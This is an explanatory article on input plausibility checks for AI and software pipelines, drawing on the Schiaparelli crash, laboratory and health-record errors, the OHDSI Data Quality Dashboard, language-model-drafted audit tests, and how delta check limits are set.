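# Input plausibility checks as a safeguard for AI in high-stakes pipelines

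## What an input plausibility check is and which errors it is meant to stop

An input plausibility check is a rule or small model that tests data before an AI system acts on it. If a value is unlikely to be true, the check blocks it, corrects it or flags it for attention. A body temperature of 370 °C would fail, as would a date of birth in the future. Clinical laboratories have run such checks on blood results for about half a century, and engineers build them into control software, where they are usually called sanity checks. They matter for AI because a typical prediction model returns an output for any number in the right format, even an absurd one.

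Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, partly because it lacked such checks. The official inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), reconstructs the descent from telemetry. Just after the parachute opened, the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor saturated, or stuck at its maximum reading, and set a warning bit. Engineers had expected the bit to clear after 15 milliseconds, but the saturation lasted about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). During that second, the guidance software treated the maximum reading as the true rotation rate and added it up over time to estimate the craft's orientation. The estimate ended up about 165 degrees off, close to upside down.

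The radar altimeter came on about a minute after the parachute opened and worked properly. It measured distance along the craft's own axis, so the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get a height. At 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, which turns a distance of 3.7 km into a height of roughly 3.6 km below the ground. Nothing on board tested whether such a height was possible. The software released the parachute and lit the braking thrusters, then shut them off after three seconds because the large negative height had pushed the craft's computed energy below the shut-off threshold. The thrusters were supposed to fire for thirty seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell the remaining 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

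The software did run one check, comparing the changes in height and speed from the radar with those from the inertial sensors, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, and that the craft could not land without one. So after a time-out, the software used the radar data anyway, together with the bad orientation. The inquiry recommended checks on the orientation, on the sign of the altitude and on its rate of change, since a craft cannot drop from 3.7 km to below ground in a second. It also recommended comparisons with gravity and with the planned timeline. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the board believed the craft might still have landed after the sensor fault, but only if the software had also had back-up modes to switch to. The board considered the fundamental cause to be the warning bit that stayed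 on too long, rather than the missing checks.

### From a vein to an alert

Hospitals now run AI models at the end of chains of instruments and software similar to the one on Schiaparelli, which carried no AI. For example, a blood potassium result may be fed to a model that predicts which ward patients are about to deteriorate. Healthy adults have roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and levels far outside that range can stop the heart.

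The earliest errors occur when blood is drawn. Clenching the fist can raise the measured potassium, as can haemolysis, in which red cells burst and release their contents into the sample. Blood taken too close to a drip contains infusion fluid, which usually dilutes it. Traces of potassium EDTA, an anticoagulant used in some tubes, raise the measured potassium and lower the measured calcium. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) attributes 62 to 68% of laboratory errors to the steps before analysis and 13 to 15% to the analysis itself.

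Samples can also be labelled with the wrong patient's name. In an observational study that Mrazek and colleagues cite, staff did not follow guidelines for identifying the patient in up to 16% of blood draws. *Right Patient, Wrong Sample* (Astion, 2006) describes a 54-year-old man awaiting knee surgery whose blood went into tubes with another patient's labels. A nurse who had taken no part in identifying him signed for the tubes. A technician found the mistake only because the other patient's haemoglobin seemed to have changed so much since the previous day. Laboratories automate this comparison as the delta check. The case was a near miss, meaning that staff caught the error before it reached a patient.

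If laboratory staff wait too long to separate the cells from the fluid, potassium leaks out of the cells. Poor calibration or a new batch of reagent can make the analyser read high or low. During transmission, someone typing the result by hand can enter 4.1 as 41 or put it in the wrong record.

An input plausibility check is also meant to stop unit errors. For potassium, confusing mmol/L with milliequivalents per litre does no harm because the number is the same in both. But 4.0 mmol/L is 15.6 in milligrams per decilitre, and 15.6 read as mmol/L is far beyond anything a clinician would expect in a living patient. Murtha, Jawara and Funk (2023) note in *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* that laboratory values can differ in unit and format even within a single healthcare network.

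Then software assembles the model's inputs. It can pick up last week's potassium instead of today's, read the wrong column, or fill a blank with a normal value that the model cannot distinguish from a measurement. The model returns a risk score, and above some threshold the system alerts a nurse. Even when the inputs are correct, the model may be wrong or the alert may not arrive. Astion cites a survey of 623 institutions in which 5% of critical laboratory values never reached hospital staff.

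A plausibility check can sit at several points along this route. Laboratories already run one before a result goes out. In autoverification, software releases the results that pass a set of rules and leaves the rest for a person to review. The tube still exists at that point, so a technician can inspect it, rerun the test or ask for a new sample. But a laboratory check runs too early to catch a bad unit conversion or a mix-up of columns further on. Those errors require a check directly before the model, on the exact numbers it is about to use. By then the tube may be gone, and the check can only compare those numbers against the record.

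An output check tests the model's prediction or recommendation, for instance by blocking a dose above a fixed maximum. It can catch faults that the model produces from good inputs, but it is weak against a bad input that leads to an ordinary-looking output. A false potassium reading of 6.8 might raise a risk score from 0.2 to 0.6, a score that many patients really have.

Long-run monitoring uses data from many cases together. Suppose a new reagent batch makes the analyser read 0.2 mmol/L high. No single result looks odd, so an input check passes all of them, but the average over several hundred patients shifts. Laboratories watch for this with moving averages of patient results. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, point out that changes in the mix of patients can disturb these methods.

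### How often the inputs are wrong

Researchers have measured error rates for several of these steps, and the figures depend heavily on how hard anyone looked.

Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, give an estimate that about 1 in 1,000 samples is mislabelled, meaning that the tube carries another patient's name, and they think this is too low. Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick (2025), in *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia*, report lower rates from a largely Australian incident programme, at 28 per 100,000 episodes (about 1 in 3,500) overall and 44.8 per 100,000 in emergency departments. These are 80th-percentile rates, so roughly four in five laboratories reported the same rate or a lower one, and a single episode can cover several tubes. The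 rates also include only the errors that laboratories noticed, and Jayanetti and colleagues say that laboratories miss many of this kind. Astion saw the same gap in 2006, when published mislabelling rates were about 0.05% but pathologists working on quality in their own hospitals typically found 0.2 to 0.3%. Staff or software stopped 85% of those tubes before a result was released, often because the name on the tube did not match the request form.

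The gap is wider for infusion fluid. The Australian benchmark for non-microbial contamination of inpatient specimens is about 41 per 100,000, or 0.04%. *An Overview of Complete Blood Count Sample Rejection Rates* reports that one haematology laboratory rejected 1,945 of 231,008 samples (0.8%) as diluted. Mrazek and colleagues found rejection rates as high as 2.2%, and all of these figures include only the specimens that someone detected.

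In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) looked for contaminated samples that nobody had caught. Dilution makes every value in a blood count fall together and recover at the next draw, so they trained models on simulated dilution to recognise that pattern, then ran them on a year of results from two American institutions. Of the inpatient blood counts that had another count shortly before and after, the models marked 2.0% at one institution and 2.3% at the other as contaminated. The laboratories had reported all of these results without comment. Doctors acted on some of them, and of the transfusions the team could assess, 9% at the first institution and 6% at the second were potentially unnecessary. Contamination also affects potassium results. When a basic metabolic panel (the group of tests that includes potassium) was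 drawn within five minutes of a marked count at the second institution, the panel showed signs of contamination too in 82% of cases.

Many drug doses depend on body weight, and three studies that checked recorded weights progressively more closely found progressively higher error rates. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* looked only for impossible combinations of height and weight, some probably caused by swapped fields, and found probable errors in 0.13% of visit records. A 2018 study by Chen, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, compared each patient's weights over time. It found that at least 0.8% of 317,115 values were wrong and that a fifth of the 10,000 patients had at least one wrong value. Murtha and colleagues used an algorithm to remove implausible weights, then read the charts and found that about 5% of weights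 were still wrong. The hospitals and patients differed, so the differences between these rates don't exactly measure the effect of closer checking, but a low error rate from a shallow check is weak evidence that the data are clean. In children's records, Hagedorn, Kirkendall and Kouril (2017), in *Assessing frequency and risk of weight entry errors in pediatrics*, found that dosing errors from wrong weights were rare and most likely in urgent and emergency settings. Dosing errors may be rare only because wrong weights are rare, so a wrong weight could still often lead to a wrong dose.

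Data on unit errors are weaker. The Emergency Nurses Association (2025) attributes about 25% of wrong-dose errors in two Pennsylvania studies to confusion between pounds and kilograms, but this is a share of reported errors, not a rate per weight recorded. Opportunities for the mistake remain common in the United States, where a 2018 survey cited by the Emergency Nurses Association (2026) found that fewer than 60% of hospitals recorded adult weights in kilograms only.

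### Counting what a check does

A check can flag a bad input, pass a good one, flag a good one by mistake or miss a bad one, and counting each outcome fully describes its accuracy. The numbers below are the ones that fit the rates Maucione and colleagues published for 1,000 randomly chosen blood counts at the University of Utah, where experts had read the charts to decide which specimens were contaminated.

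| | Contaminated | Not contaminated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 32 | 942 | 974 |
| Total | 53 | 947 | 1,000 |

The 5 flags on good specimens are false alarms, and the 32 bad specimens that got through are missed errors. Sensitivity is the share of wrong inputs that the check flags, here 21 of 53, or 40%. Specificity is the share of correct inputs that the check lets through, here 942 of 947, or 99.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real error, here 21 of 26, or 81%.

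Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this model, which was right 963 times in 1,000, because a check that never flagged anything would have been right 947 times. The team set the flagging threshold so that at least four in five flags would be correct, which lowered the model's sensitivity. The missed errors also help explain why the model flagged only 2% of specimens when an earlier expert review had put contamination at about 4%. If four-fifths of the flagged specimens are contaminated, and these make up only two-fifths of all contaminated specimens, the total is about 4%.

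Positive predictive value also depends on how common the error is. If an error affected 1 result in 1,000, a check with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 40 of the 100 wrong results among 100,000, along with about 500 correct ones, so only about 7 in 100 flags would be real errors. This model also used the patient's next blood count as well as the previous one. A live check would not have the next count, because it must run before the deterioration model does.

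### Plausible and true

A live check also lacks the experts' verdict that supplied the columns of that table. It can only test whether a value could reasonably be true given the rest of the record, and plausible values are often false. In the specimens that Maucione and colleagues' models marked as contaminated, the typical share of infusion fluid was 13 or 14%. If the fluid contains no potassium, a 14% share lowers a true potassium of 4.5 mmol/L to 3.9, and both values are normal. The same dilution lowers a haemoglobin of 7.8 grams per decilitre to 6.7, which is below the common transfusion threshold of 7 but is still a value that hospitals see every day.

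Plausibility checks also catch some unit errors and miss others. Potassium entered in milligrams per decilitre falls far outside any sensible range, but pounds and kilograms differ only by a factor of 2.2, so a 10 kg toddler entered as 22 kg appears to weigh as much as an ordinary six-year-old. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that many systems raise no alert when a weight in pounds looks like a reasonable number. A mislabelled tube can be even harder to catch, because its values are all true measurements of a different patient.

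Implausible values can also be true. A patient in kidney failure may have a potassium of 7.5, and an accurate input to the deterioration model matters most for a patient like this. Murtha and colleagues cite a rule-based check on height and weight that made more mistakes with underweight and obese people than with people of normal weight. False alarms can therefore be more common for unusual patients, and a check that deletes whatever it flags would remove some of the most important readings.

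A value that is plausible on its own can be implausible in context. Checking the toddler's weight against age would reveal that 22 kg is wrong. Schiaparelli's estimate that it was upside down was conceivable on its own, but its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which Tolker-Nielsen counts as proof that the estimate was impossible. No rule on board checked the estimate against the radar data.

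Most evidence on plausibility checks comes from data that people read or simple software used, and few studies examine checks placed around AI models. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found that many AI applications in clinical chemistry, including error detectors, rest mainly on retrospective or internally validated studies. They also describe an experiment close to the potassium example, in which Yesil and colleagues fed a sepsis prediction model laboratory values with 26 combinations of realistic measurement bias. The model's performance shifted by varying amounts, but its ability to separate septic patients from others showed no statistically significant change. Some models may therefore tolerate small biases without much help from a check, but a mislabelled tube or a wrong unit can change the inputs far more than a calibration error does.

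## Writing the rules

A plausibility rule compares an input with something else, such as an allowed format, a fixed limit, another field or the patient's earlier values. The table lists the kinds of rule roughly from weakest to strongest, except for completeness, which comes last because it concerns missing values, not wrong ones. The limits are only examples.

| Kind of rule | Example | An error it finds |
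|---|---|---|
| Type and format | Potassium must be a number | "Haemolysed" typed in place of a result |
| Unit | Potassium must carry the unit mmol/L | A result in mg/dL from another laboratory |
| Possible range | Potassium must lie between 1 and 15 mmol/L | 4.1 typed as 41 |
| Agreement between fields | A prostate cancer diagnosis needs a male patient | A diagnosis filed in the wrong person's record |
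| Order of events | A sample's collection must come before its result | A mistyped date |
| Change since the last value | Haemoglobin must not move by more than a set amount in a day | A mislabelled tube |
| Completeness | A potassium result from the past 24 hours must exist | A missing test that software would otherwise fill with a normal value |

The first three kinds need only the value and its label, so they work even for a patient the hospital has never seen. They find crude errors, which can affect other values in the data. The CLIF Consortium's *Data Quality Assurance Framework*, written for intensive-care data, gives the example of a weight column that contains "abc". In common data software, one such entry turns the whole column from numbers into text.

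A unit rule catches fewer errors than one might expect because it checks only the label. If someone enters a weight in pounds in a field labelled kilograms, the label is correct, so the rule accepts the value.

Rules that compare fields or dates catch more errors, but more valid records break them. For example, a transgender woman can have prostate cancer. Hospitals also add administrative entries to a record after a patient has died, so one widely used rule flags an entry as an error only if it is dated more than 60 days after death.

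### One weight, four rules

Suppose a nurse weighs an adult at 154 pounds, which is 70 kg, and types 154 into a field for kilograms. A rule that accepts 30 to 250 kg would pass this entry, since some adults weigh 154 kg. Lowering the upper limit to 150 kg would reject it, but would also reject correct entries for patients who weigh more than that. The lower limit would still miss a 60 kg adult whose weight was entered in pounds, as 132.

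A rule based on body-mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, does better. If the patient is 1.75 m tall, the true BMI is 22.9 and the recorded weight raises it to 50.3. A BMI of 50 is unusual, but some people have one, so the rule justifies asking the nurse about the weight rather than rejecting it. The rule works less well for thin patients, because typing pounds as kilograms multiplies BMI by 2.2. This takes a very thin person from 18 to about 40, a value hospitals see often.

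A rule that compares today's weight of 154 kg with last month's 70 kg would flag today's entry, because nobody gains 84 kg in a month. The numbers also suggest that today's weight was entered in pounds, since 154 pounds is about 70 kg. But the comparison only shows that the two weights disagree, not which one is wrong. If last month's weight had been entered in pounds instead, the same rule would flag today's correct 70 kg.

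A first-time patient has no previous weight to compare, and the body-mass rule cannot run if nobody has measured the patient's height. A weight of 154 pounds entered as 154 kilograms then goes straight into the dose calculation, and a drug given at 1 mg per kilogram comes out at 154 mg instead of 70 mg. Hagedorn and colleagues found that such errors in children were most likely in urgent and emergency care, where staff may well have no earlier weight on record. A rule that could not run should therefore return "not tested" rather than a pass.

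### A man 6.2 centimetres tall

In February 2021 Liam Thorp, a 32-year-old Liverpool journalist with no underlying health conditions, was offered a Covid vaccine early. His GP surgery had recorded his height as 6.2 cm instead of 6 ft 2 in, which gave him a BMI of 28,000, according to The Guardian's *'6.2cm-tall man' offered priority Covid vaccine after NHS blunder* (2021). HuffPost UK's *People Are Being Offered Jabs Because The NHS Has Got Their Heights* describes a similar mix-up, in which a woman of 5 ft 7 in was recorded as 57 cm tall and offered a flu vaccine.

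A BMI of 28,000 at a height of 6.2 cm implies a weight of about 108 kg, which at Thorp's real height gives a BMI of about 30. Almost any range rule on height would have caught the 6.2 cm. The 57 cm height is harder to catch because it is normal for a young baby, so a rule has to compare height with age.

*Alexander Reid*, a report by the coroner Oliver Longstaff (2024) to the health service and its software suppliers, describes a similar mistake with far worse consequences. In 2004 a clinician recorded Reid, then 11, as 145 cm tall and weighing 145 kg. This gave him a BMI of 68.97, compared with 14.88 at age nine. In March 2021, aged 28, he received the AstraZeneca vaccine after an early invitation. About two weeks later, official advice favoured other vaccines for people under 30 having their first dose. Reid had his second dose in May and died in June of a clotting disorder caused by the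 vaccine. Longstaff concluded that Reid would not have died when he did if the surgery's software had challenged the entry.

Wide limits would not have caught Reid's entry. TPP (2024), which supplies the SystmOne record software used by Reid's practice, replied that SystmOne accepts heights up to 3 m, weights up to 500 kg and a BMI from 0 to 150. Thorp's BMI of 28,000 would have failed the BMI limit, but Reid's entry passes all three. Reid's entry was also never typed into SystmOne, because the practice used different software in 2004 and moved its old records across in 2019. A check on typed entries would therefore have needed a matching check on imported data. A rule that flags large changes between readings could easily have caught the entry, since Reid's recorded BMI had more than quadrupled in two years.

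A later stage of the pipeline checked BMI values. In February 2021 the national health service ran patients' records through QCovid, an algorithm that identified people at high risk from Covid. NHS England (2024) says the software ignored any BMI more than five years old, raised values below 15 to 15 and lowered values above 47 to 47. If it had no usable BMI, it used 31. Reid's entry was 17 years old, so the algorithm would have received 31, and NHS England thinks it unlikely that the wrong BMI put him on the national high-risk list. The inquest had heard expert evidence that a specification for finding vulnerable patients did pick him out because of that BMI. Both accounts can be true if the specification used the GP record directly, without the checks applied before QCovid. NHS England could not say what rules local areas had applied to their own lists.

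The cap at 47 would have helped Thorp less. It would have changed his recorded BMI from 28,000 to 47, which is still severe obesity, when his real BMI was about 30.

### A common vocabulary

Organisations that check health records once sorted and named their rules in different ways. In *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework*, Kahn and colleagues (2016) reviewed the existing terms, consulted the people who produce and use such data, and settled on three categories.

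Conformance means that data fit the required format and structure. OHDSI's *Data Quality*, a chapter in a handbook for health-data researchers, gives examples of its three subcategories. Value conformance covers allowed types and codes, such as whether a doctor's specialty is on the official list. Relational conformance covers links between tables, such as whether the doctor named on a prescription exists in the table of doctors. Computational conformance covers whether a calculation gives the recorded result, such as whether a stored BMI matches the stored height and weight. NHS England's letter about Reid would fail that test, because it gives his BMI as 69.87, but a weight of 145 kg and a height of 145 cm give 68.97. Two digits are swapped, an error that no range rule could detect.

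Completeness means that values are present, and it has no subcategories. Plausibility means that values are believable. Its three subcategories are uniqueness (whether each patient appears only once), atemporal plausibility (including ranges and most comparisons between fields), and temporal plausibility (including the order of events and changes over time).

The framework also distinguishes verification, which uses an organisation's own data and knowledge, from validation, which compares the data with an accepted outside standard. A hospital can find a potassium reading of 41 by verification alone. Comparing its recorded deaths with a national death register would be validation. Checks in front of a live model are mostly verification, because an outside standard is seldom available in the seconds before the model runs.

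People write far more rules of some kinds than of others. *A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* sorted 11,023 checks into the framework's categories and found that about half tested atemporal plausibility, 18% value conformance, and 13% atemporal completeness. Roughly a fifth covered everything else, including the comparison over time that would have caught the 154 kg.

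### Four thousand checks from 24 templates

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an open research collaboration, built the framework into free software called the Data Quality Dashboard. Its members first convert their records to a shared structure, the OMOP Common Data Model, in which every database uses the same table and column names. A single template can therefore produce many checks. For example, one template counts the records whose value in a given field is below a given limit. It finds patients with impossible ages when the field is year of birth and the limit is 1850, and negative drug supplies when the field is days of supply and the limit is 0.

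*Increasing trust in real-world evidence through evaluation of observational data quality* (Blacketer, Defalco and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OHDSI's *DataQualityDashboard* with 20 templates, which expanded into more than 3,300 checks. Of these, 2,126 tested plausibility, 779 conformance and 396 completeness. The tool's current documentation lists 24 templates and about 4,000 checks.

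Each check returns the percentage of records that break its rule, and the software compares this with a threshold. *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them* (Blacketer, 2026) describes the threshold as the percentage of bad records the user is willing to accept. A single bad record fails the check if the threshold is 0, and the check cannot fail if it is 100. Experts chose the default thresholds, and users can change them for each database and note their reasons.

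The right threshold depends on the rule. OHDSI (2024) always sets it to 0 for "fatal" checks, which protect the structure of the database. One such check is that no two patients share an identifier. For checks on the data model's conventions, the threshold should be 0 in theory, though some failures may be unavoidable. For checks that describe the source data, including most range rules, it depends on the source and the purpose of the analysis. The template for implausibly high values defaults to 1%, so a table of a million prescriptions could contain almost 10,000 for more than a year's supply and still pass.

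Most checks pass in the published runs. In a seven-hour run of 3,124 checks on a database of American Medicaid insurance claims, Blacketer and colleagues found 30 failures. The most useful finding was that about 19% of procedure records had no standard code, because the conversion software did not recognise dental codes. The team added those codes and ran the conversion again. In *Transforming and evaluating the UK Biobank to the OMOP Common Data Model*, 3,399 checks passed and 18 failed. Nine of the failures came from mistakes in matching codes by hand, and seven from codes with no match. The other two involved sex and diagnosis, including 41 records of male infertility in participants not recorded as male. *The OMOP common data model in Australian primary care data* reports that 97% of 3,570 checks passed, and *Evaluating the impact of OMOP-CDM on data quality insight generation* reports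 75 failures in 2,344 checks on hospital patients with respiratory disease.

A check passes as long as its failures stay under the threshold, so these pass rates can hide missing or implausible values. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* nevertheless takes a 100% pass rate for completeness and plausibility to mean that there were none. A check may also pass when there is no data to test. The Medicaid database holds no laboratory results, but its total left out only the checks on three empty tables, so it probably included range checks on laboratory values that did not exist. The dashboard is best at finding faults in data conversion, which tend to affect thousands of records at once. One patient's weight mistakenly entered in pounds would not push the failures over the 1% threshold.

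### From a dataset to a single record

A live check has to judge one record before a model uses it. Many of the dashboard's checks already contain a condition that works on single rows. For each range check, OHDSI supplies a short database query that lists the rows above the limit. A live check has to drop the percentage threshold, because a tolerance of 1% cannot apply to a single value, which either breaks the rule or does not.

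Without that tolerance, the limits matter more. A limit that a few healthy people exceed does no harm in a dataset check, because their number stays under the threshold, but in a live check each of them sets off a false alarm. So the limits need to account for age, sex and unit, and also the patient's own history for some measurements.

Checks on distributions cannot run on a single record. For example, a hospital needs records from many patients to test whether the proportion with diabetes is close to what it expects. These checks belong in the long-run monitoring that catches a badly calibrated analyser.

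A live check also has perhaps a second to run and can use only past data, whereas the dashboard can take seven hours and use a patient's whole record, including what happened afterwards. The live check needs immediate access to the patient's last weight or haemoglobin, and it cannot make the comparison if the system holding that value is slow or down.

For databases that receive data in batches, Blacketer and colleagues recommend running conformance and completeness checks when engineers first set up the conversion, then plausibility checks on every new batch. They reason that the structure should not change while the data model and vocabulary stay the same. That is less certain with a live feed, because a laboratory can update its software overnight and start sending a different unit. Type, unit and completeness rules take almost no computing time, so it makes sense to run them on every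 record.

### Experts, percentiles and language models

Experts wrote most of the rules in use. A team of physicians set the dashboard's limits for laboratory values, and according to OHDSI they aimed to flag values that are biologically implausible, not merely abnormal. That is the right aim for a check that must accept real values from very sick patients, but it also means such limits miss errors like 154 kg, a possible weight for somebody.

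Experts also make mistakes, and the dashboard's change log records several. One rule about release dates was reversed, so it failed databases whose dates were in the correct order. Another rule flagged large drug quantities that were normal for some liquid medicines, and OHDSI switched it off. Some thresholds were set to 0 instead of 95 or 100, and others to 100 instead of 0. A threshold wrongly set to 100 is harder to notice because the check passes whatever the data contain, while a threshold that is too strict produces failures that someone will investigate.

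Limits can be set from percentiles of past data instead of by a committee. NHS England's BMI limits of 15 and 47 work this way: 99.9% of British values lie between them, and NHS England described values outside that range as likely mistakes. But if the figure is right, about 1,000 people in every million fall outside the range, and some of them really are that thin or that heavy. A percentile rule flags a fixed share of the data it came from, whether or not those values are wrong. If the past data contain many errors, those errors also widen the limits.

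A language model can draft rules that would take experts a long time to write by hand. In *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025), Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a disease, a region and a description of a database's fields. The model searched the web for published figures and turned them into tests. One test checked whether 55 to 70% of people with type 2 diabetes had fatty liver disease. A second GPT-4o agent searched again and corrected figures or discarded tests. The model never received patient records. It produced ordinary code, which ran separately on the data. Most prevalence tests allowed a 15% deviation from the published figure.

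The team tried this on four groups of patients from three datasets and got 55 to 73 tests per group. A reviewer judged that 23 to 43 of the tests in each group had correct expected values. Of these, 20 to 43 per group failed, each revealing a discrepancy in data that had passed standard format checks. One failure revealed that MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database, stores diagnosis codes without their decimal points, so a standard search for heart failure found almost no patients. The codes had passed format checks because they were all present and looked valid.

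Most of the other failures give little help in finding the bad data, because between 90 and 97% of all the tests failed. In two of the four groups, every valid test failed. Loosening the tolerance from 10% to 30% barely changed the result, so overly strict limits were not the main reason for the failures.

Comparison with the general population is part of the problem. Intensive-care patients are sicker than the public, and All of Us, an American research programme that supplied two of the groups, seeks out people who are underrepresented in medical research. The tests correctly detected that All of Us has a higher proportion of women than the population, and Girshovitz and colleagues count this as evidence that the method works. But the difference comes from recruitment and doesn't indicate an error in any record.

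Other failures came from the tests or from the way the team had assembled the groups. One test found that nobody with type 2 diabetes was taking metformin, the usual first drug for the disease. The team attributes many such zeros in drug tests to codes more specific than the ones in the data. In another test, the expected figure for men with diabetes was 51%, but the result was 13.4%. The expected figure appears to be the share of people with diabetes who are men, which is roughly half, while 13.4% looks like the share of men who have diabetes, given that 11.8% of the whole group had it.

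The evaluation also relied on a single reviewer to judge the expected values, and the share of tests with a valid source ranged from 35% to 93% between groups. Nobody planted errors in the data, so the results cannot show how many real errors the tests would miss. Newer language models would probably find better sources and write fewer faulty tests, but intensive-care patients would still differ from the general public. Girshovitz and colleagues worry that researchers will take the absence of a warning as proof that data are sound. They recommend reporting "inconclusive" when a test has no reference value, much as a change rule should do for a first-time patient.

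Nearly all of these tests check whole groups, so they could not have caught the 154 kg value. Girshovitz and colleagues suggest extending the method to check the order of events and the plausibility of doses. Such rules can run on a single record. Because the model writes the code in advance, a clinician could read and correct each rule before it affects a patient.

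## Setting the limits and predicting false alarms

Whether a doctor or a language model writes it, every rule about change over time needs a limit, such as the most that haemoglobin may change in a day. Most of the evidence on how to set these limits comes from the delta check, the laboratory version of such a rule.

*The Multi-Item Univariate Delta Check Method* (Rheem and Lee, 1998) credits the delta check to a 1967 paper by Lindberg. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) traces its use for finding misidentified specimens to a 1974 proposal by Nosanchuk and Gottman. *Patients as their own controls* (Ladenson, 1975) described a computer system called "delta check" that followed every test in the chemistry laboratory of a 1,200-bed hospital. After 22 months, Ladenson concluded that misidentified specimens were a serious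 problem that the usual quality controls did not detect. Those controls normally check whether an analyser measures control material accurately, so they cannot reveal that a specimen came from the wrong patient.

Hong and colleagues list four common forms of the check. If a patient's potassium rises from 4.0 to 5.2 mmol/L in two days, the absolute change is 1.2 mmol/L and the percentage change is 30%. Dividing each by the time between samples gives a rate of change of 0.6 mmol/L per day and a rate of percentage change of 15% per day. Ford (2015) reports that in a survey of 49 laboratories, about half the limits were absolute and half were percentages. Rates suit tests whose results drift over weeks, but they exaggerate small changes between samples taken close together. For example, a rise of 0.3 mmol/L in six hours gives a rate of 1.2 mmol/L per day.

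### A limit from biology

Potassium varies a little from day to day in a healthy person, and the analyser adds some variation of its own. The reference change value is the smallest change that this ordinary variation is unlikely to explain:

reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analytical variation, the spread of repeated measurements of the same material. CVi is the within-person variation, the spread of one person's true values around their own average. Both are standard deviations, written as percentages of the average. The squares of independent variations add, so the spread of a single result is √(CVa² + CVi²). A delta check subtracts one result from another, and both have this spread, so the formula multiplies it by √2. It also multiplies by 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its average.

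With a CVa of 2% and a CVi of 4.5%, the squares add up to 24.25, and the square root gives a spread of 4.92% for one result. Multiplying by √2 and then by 1.96 gives a limit of about 14%. After a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L, the check would flag a new result below about 3.45 or above about 4.55.

A stable patient's results should exceed this limit in 5% of comparisons, but hospital inpatients are often not stable. Hong and colleagues tested reference change values on 491,699 pairs of inpatient results at a hospital in Seoul. Their potassium limit of 13.3% flagged 18% of pairs, while the hospital's existing limit of 1.2 mmol/L flagged 1.8%. For glucose, the new limit flagged 46% of pairs and the old one flagged 2.5%. The formula accounts for variation in healthy people but not for the effects of illness, drips, drugs and meals.

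The team then tried to reduce the share of pairs flagged. Replacing 1.96 with 2.58, which covers 99% of ordinary variation, cut the potassium rate to 9.3%. Ignoring pairs in which both results were normal cut it to 5.2%, though a check with that exemption would also miss any mix-up between two patients with normal potassium. A third version multiplied the percentage by twice the top of the normal range, which gives an absolute limit of about 1.8 mmol/L for potassium. It flagged under 2% of pairs for every test except glucose. But Hong and colleagues planted no errors in the data, so their "detection rates" measure how often pairs were flagged, and a lower rate may mean that more errors got through.

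### A limit from a flag rate

A laboratory can also choose how many results to flag, then set the limits to match. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) calculated the percentage change from each result to the next in a year of inpatient data from a Barcelona hospital and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. For potassium, these were −19% and +22%. Nearly all past results were presumably correct, so each test has a false-alarm rate of about 10%. They write that they chose the 10% figure arbitrarily, taking into account the staff available to review flags.

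Because these limits come from inpatient data, they allow for the effects of illness and treatment. The Barcelona limits for glucose are −37% and +68%, whereas the formula gave 17% in Seoul.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on 43 reports that staff had identified as wrong, 31 because of intravenous treatment and 12 because of mislabelling. Limits for potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin together caught all 43. This may overstate how well the limits work, because the 43 could not include errors that staff had missed. Combining tests also increases false alarms. Five tests that each flag 10% of correct results would flag 41% of correct samples if their changes were unrelated, and somewhat fewer if some of the results tend to change together.

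Only 55% of the Barcelona potassium results had an earlier result to compare with. The other 45% would go untested, whatever the limit.

A single limit rarely suits every ward in a hospital. Dialysis sharply changes potassium, creatinine and urea, which are among the tests that laboratories most often check. Kampfrath (2017), in *Delta Checks Checkup*, calculated separate limits for kidney wards and other wards at a Californian hospital. Applying the other wards' limits to kidney patients doubled the number of flags, while using the kidney wards' wider limits elsewhere could miss errors.

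### What planted errors show

Measuring sensitivity requires data with known errors. For *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century*, Ovens and Naugler (2012) collected about 8,000 pairs of results for each of five tests from Calgary inpatients tested twice within 96 hours. Their program swapped the second results of randomly chosen patients to give an error rate of 1%, then applied six delta checks from the literature. They ran it ten times and averaged each check's performance. Some of these averages are below.

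| Test and limit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium, change of 1.4 mmol/L | 10.2% | 98.5% |
| Potassium, change of 20% | 18.6% | 93.6% |
| Sodium, change of 7 mmol/L | 20.4% | 97.4% |
| Creatinine, change of 50% | 26.0% | 97.8% |
| Creatinine, tight limit on daily change | 82.8% | 50.0% |

Most sensitivities were below 20%. The body keeps potassium and sodium within narrow ranges, so another person's result usually looks much like the patient's own. Creatinine, a waste product whose level depends on muscle mass and kidney function, differs more between people. But the limit that found 82.8% of the swaps also flagged half of the correct results.

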